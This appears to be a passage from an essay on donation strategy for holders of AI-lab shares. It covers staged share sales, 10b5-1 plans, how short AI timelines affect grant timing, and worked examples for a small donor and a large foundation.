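Selling shares in stages offers only limited protection against a long decline. Suppose a donor sells an eighth of their shares now and another eighth every three months. They would receive 29% less than by selling everything at the start if the price falls 10% each quarter, and 43% more if it rises 10% each quarter. The donor is therefore still exposed to changes in the share price, though less so after each sale.

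Many insiders stage their sales through a 10b5-1 plan, which fixes the dates and amounts in advance and then runs automatically. The Standard reported that Anthropic had considered requiring rank-and-file staff to use these plans. The plans stop people from holding out for a better price and help protect them from accusations of trading on inside information. But they are slow to change, because a new schedule generally starts a new waiting period of 30 days for ordinary staff and at least 90 days for directors and officers.

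When timelines are short, selling shares in stages can be far worse than a few months' delay. Suppose transformative AI arrives at the start of 2030 and a grant needs two years to produce results. Money must then reach grantees by the start of 2028. If a donor sells in eight equal quarterly batches starting in November 2027, only the first batch is sold in time, and the other seven eighths of the shares are sold too late.

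A donor can avoid this by first selling enough for the next two years of grants, then selling only the rest in stages. Our co-founder plans to grant $500 million in 2027 and 2028, so the listing cash and one early sale would cover it. The employee wants to grant everything within two years and has too few shares to move the price, so has little reason to spread the sales beyond August.

### The small donor

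The small donor has to decide whether to give before the new money arrives. Suppose their savings earn 7% a year. If lab shareholders start giving on a large scale, a dollar might do half as much good next year as it does now, and 40% as much the year after. The table measures good in thousands of today's dollars:

| What happens | Give $60,000 now | Give a third each year for three years |
|---|---|---|
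| New money crowds the field | 60 | 40 |
| No crowding | 60 | 64 |

If the donor gives early and the wave never comes, they lose about 7% of the good they could have done. If they spread their giving out and the wave does come, they lose a third. They should therefore give early unless they are very confident that there will be no crowding. Short timelines would strengthen the case for giving early.

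This donor can also fund watchdogs that refuse industry money, which lab shareholders can't, and can give a candidate as much as a billionaire can. So they might give $45,000 to young organisations by March 2027 and keep $15,000 outside a DAF for political work that year.

If one young project in 25 becomes a great success, five grants have an 82% chance of producing none. Unless the donor knows a particular group unusually well, it may be better to give the $45,000 to a fund that backs dozens of projects.

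The advice to hurry reverses if a donor believes the new donors will avoid the work he or she cares about. For example, someone who funds campaigns to pause AI, and doesn't expect Anthropic's shareholders to do the same, could reasonably give a third each year.

### The foundation

The foundation's most urgent decision is how many shares to sell. Suppose they are equally likely to triple or to fall by 80%, and that anything it sells keeps its value as cash. The last row assumes that each doubling of the foundation's money adds the same amount of good:

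| | Sell nothing | Sell half the shares |
|---|---|---|
| Total if the shares triple | $56 billion | $38 billion |
| Total if they fall 80% | $5.6 billion | $12.8 billion |
| Average | $30.8 billion | $25.4 billion |
| Certain sum that would do as much good | $17.7 billion | $22.1 billion |

Selling half the shares lowers the average outcome by $5.4 billion but does more good, because the foundation needs money much more after a crash than after a boom. Other safety donors would lose their fortunes in the same crash, so the case for selling is stronger than the table shows. Selling would also reduce the trustees' conflict of interest over grants that might hurt the company.

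The foundation could sell $9 billion of shares in four equal parts during 2027. It could grant $300 million that year, $700 million in 2028 and $1.5 billion in 2029 if it finds enough good projects. Its $2 billion of bonds would cover the first two years' grants twice over, so it could keep its promises to grantees even if the shares crashed before the first sale.

The foundation should keep its shares if it believes its last billion dollars would do as much good as its first. That might be true if it could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars on AI labour. It should then compare its options by their average outcome, and selling nothing would be better by about a fifth.
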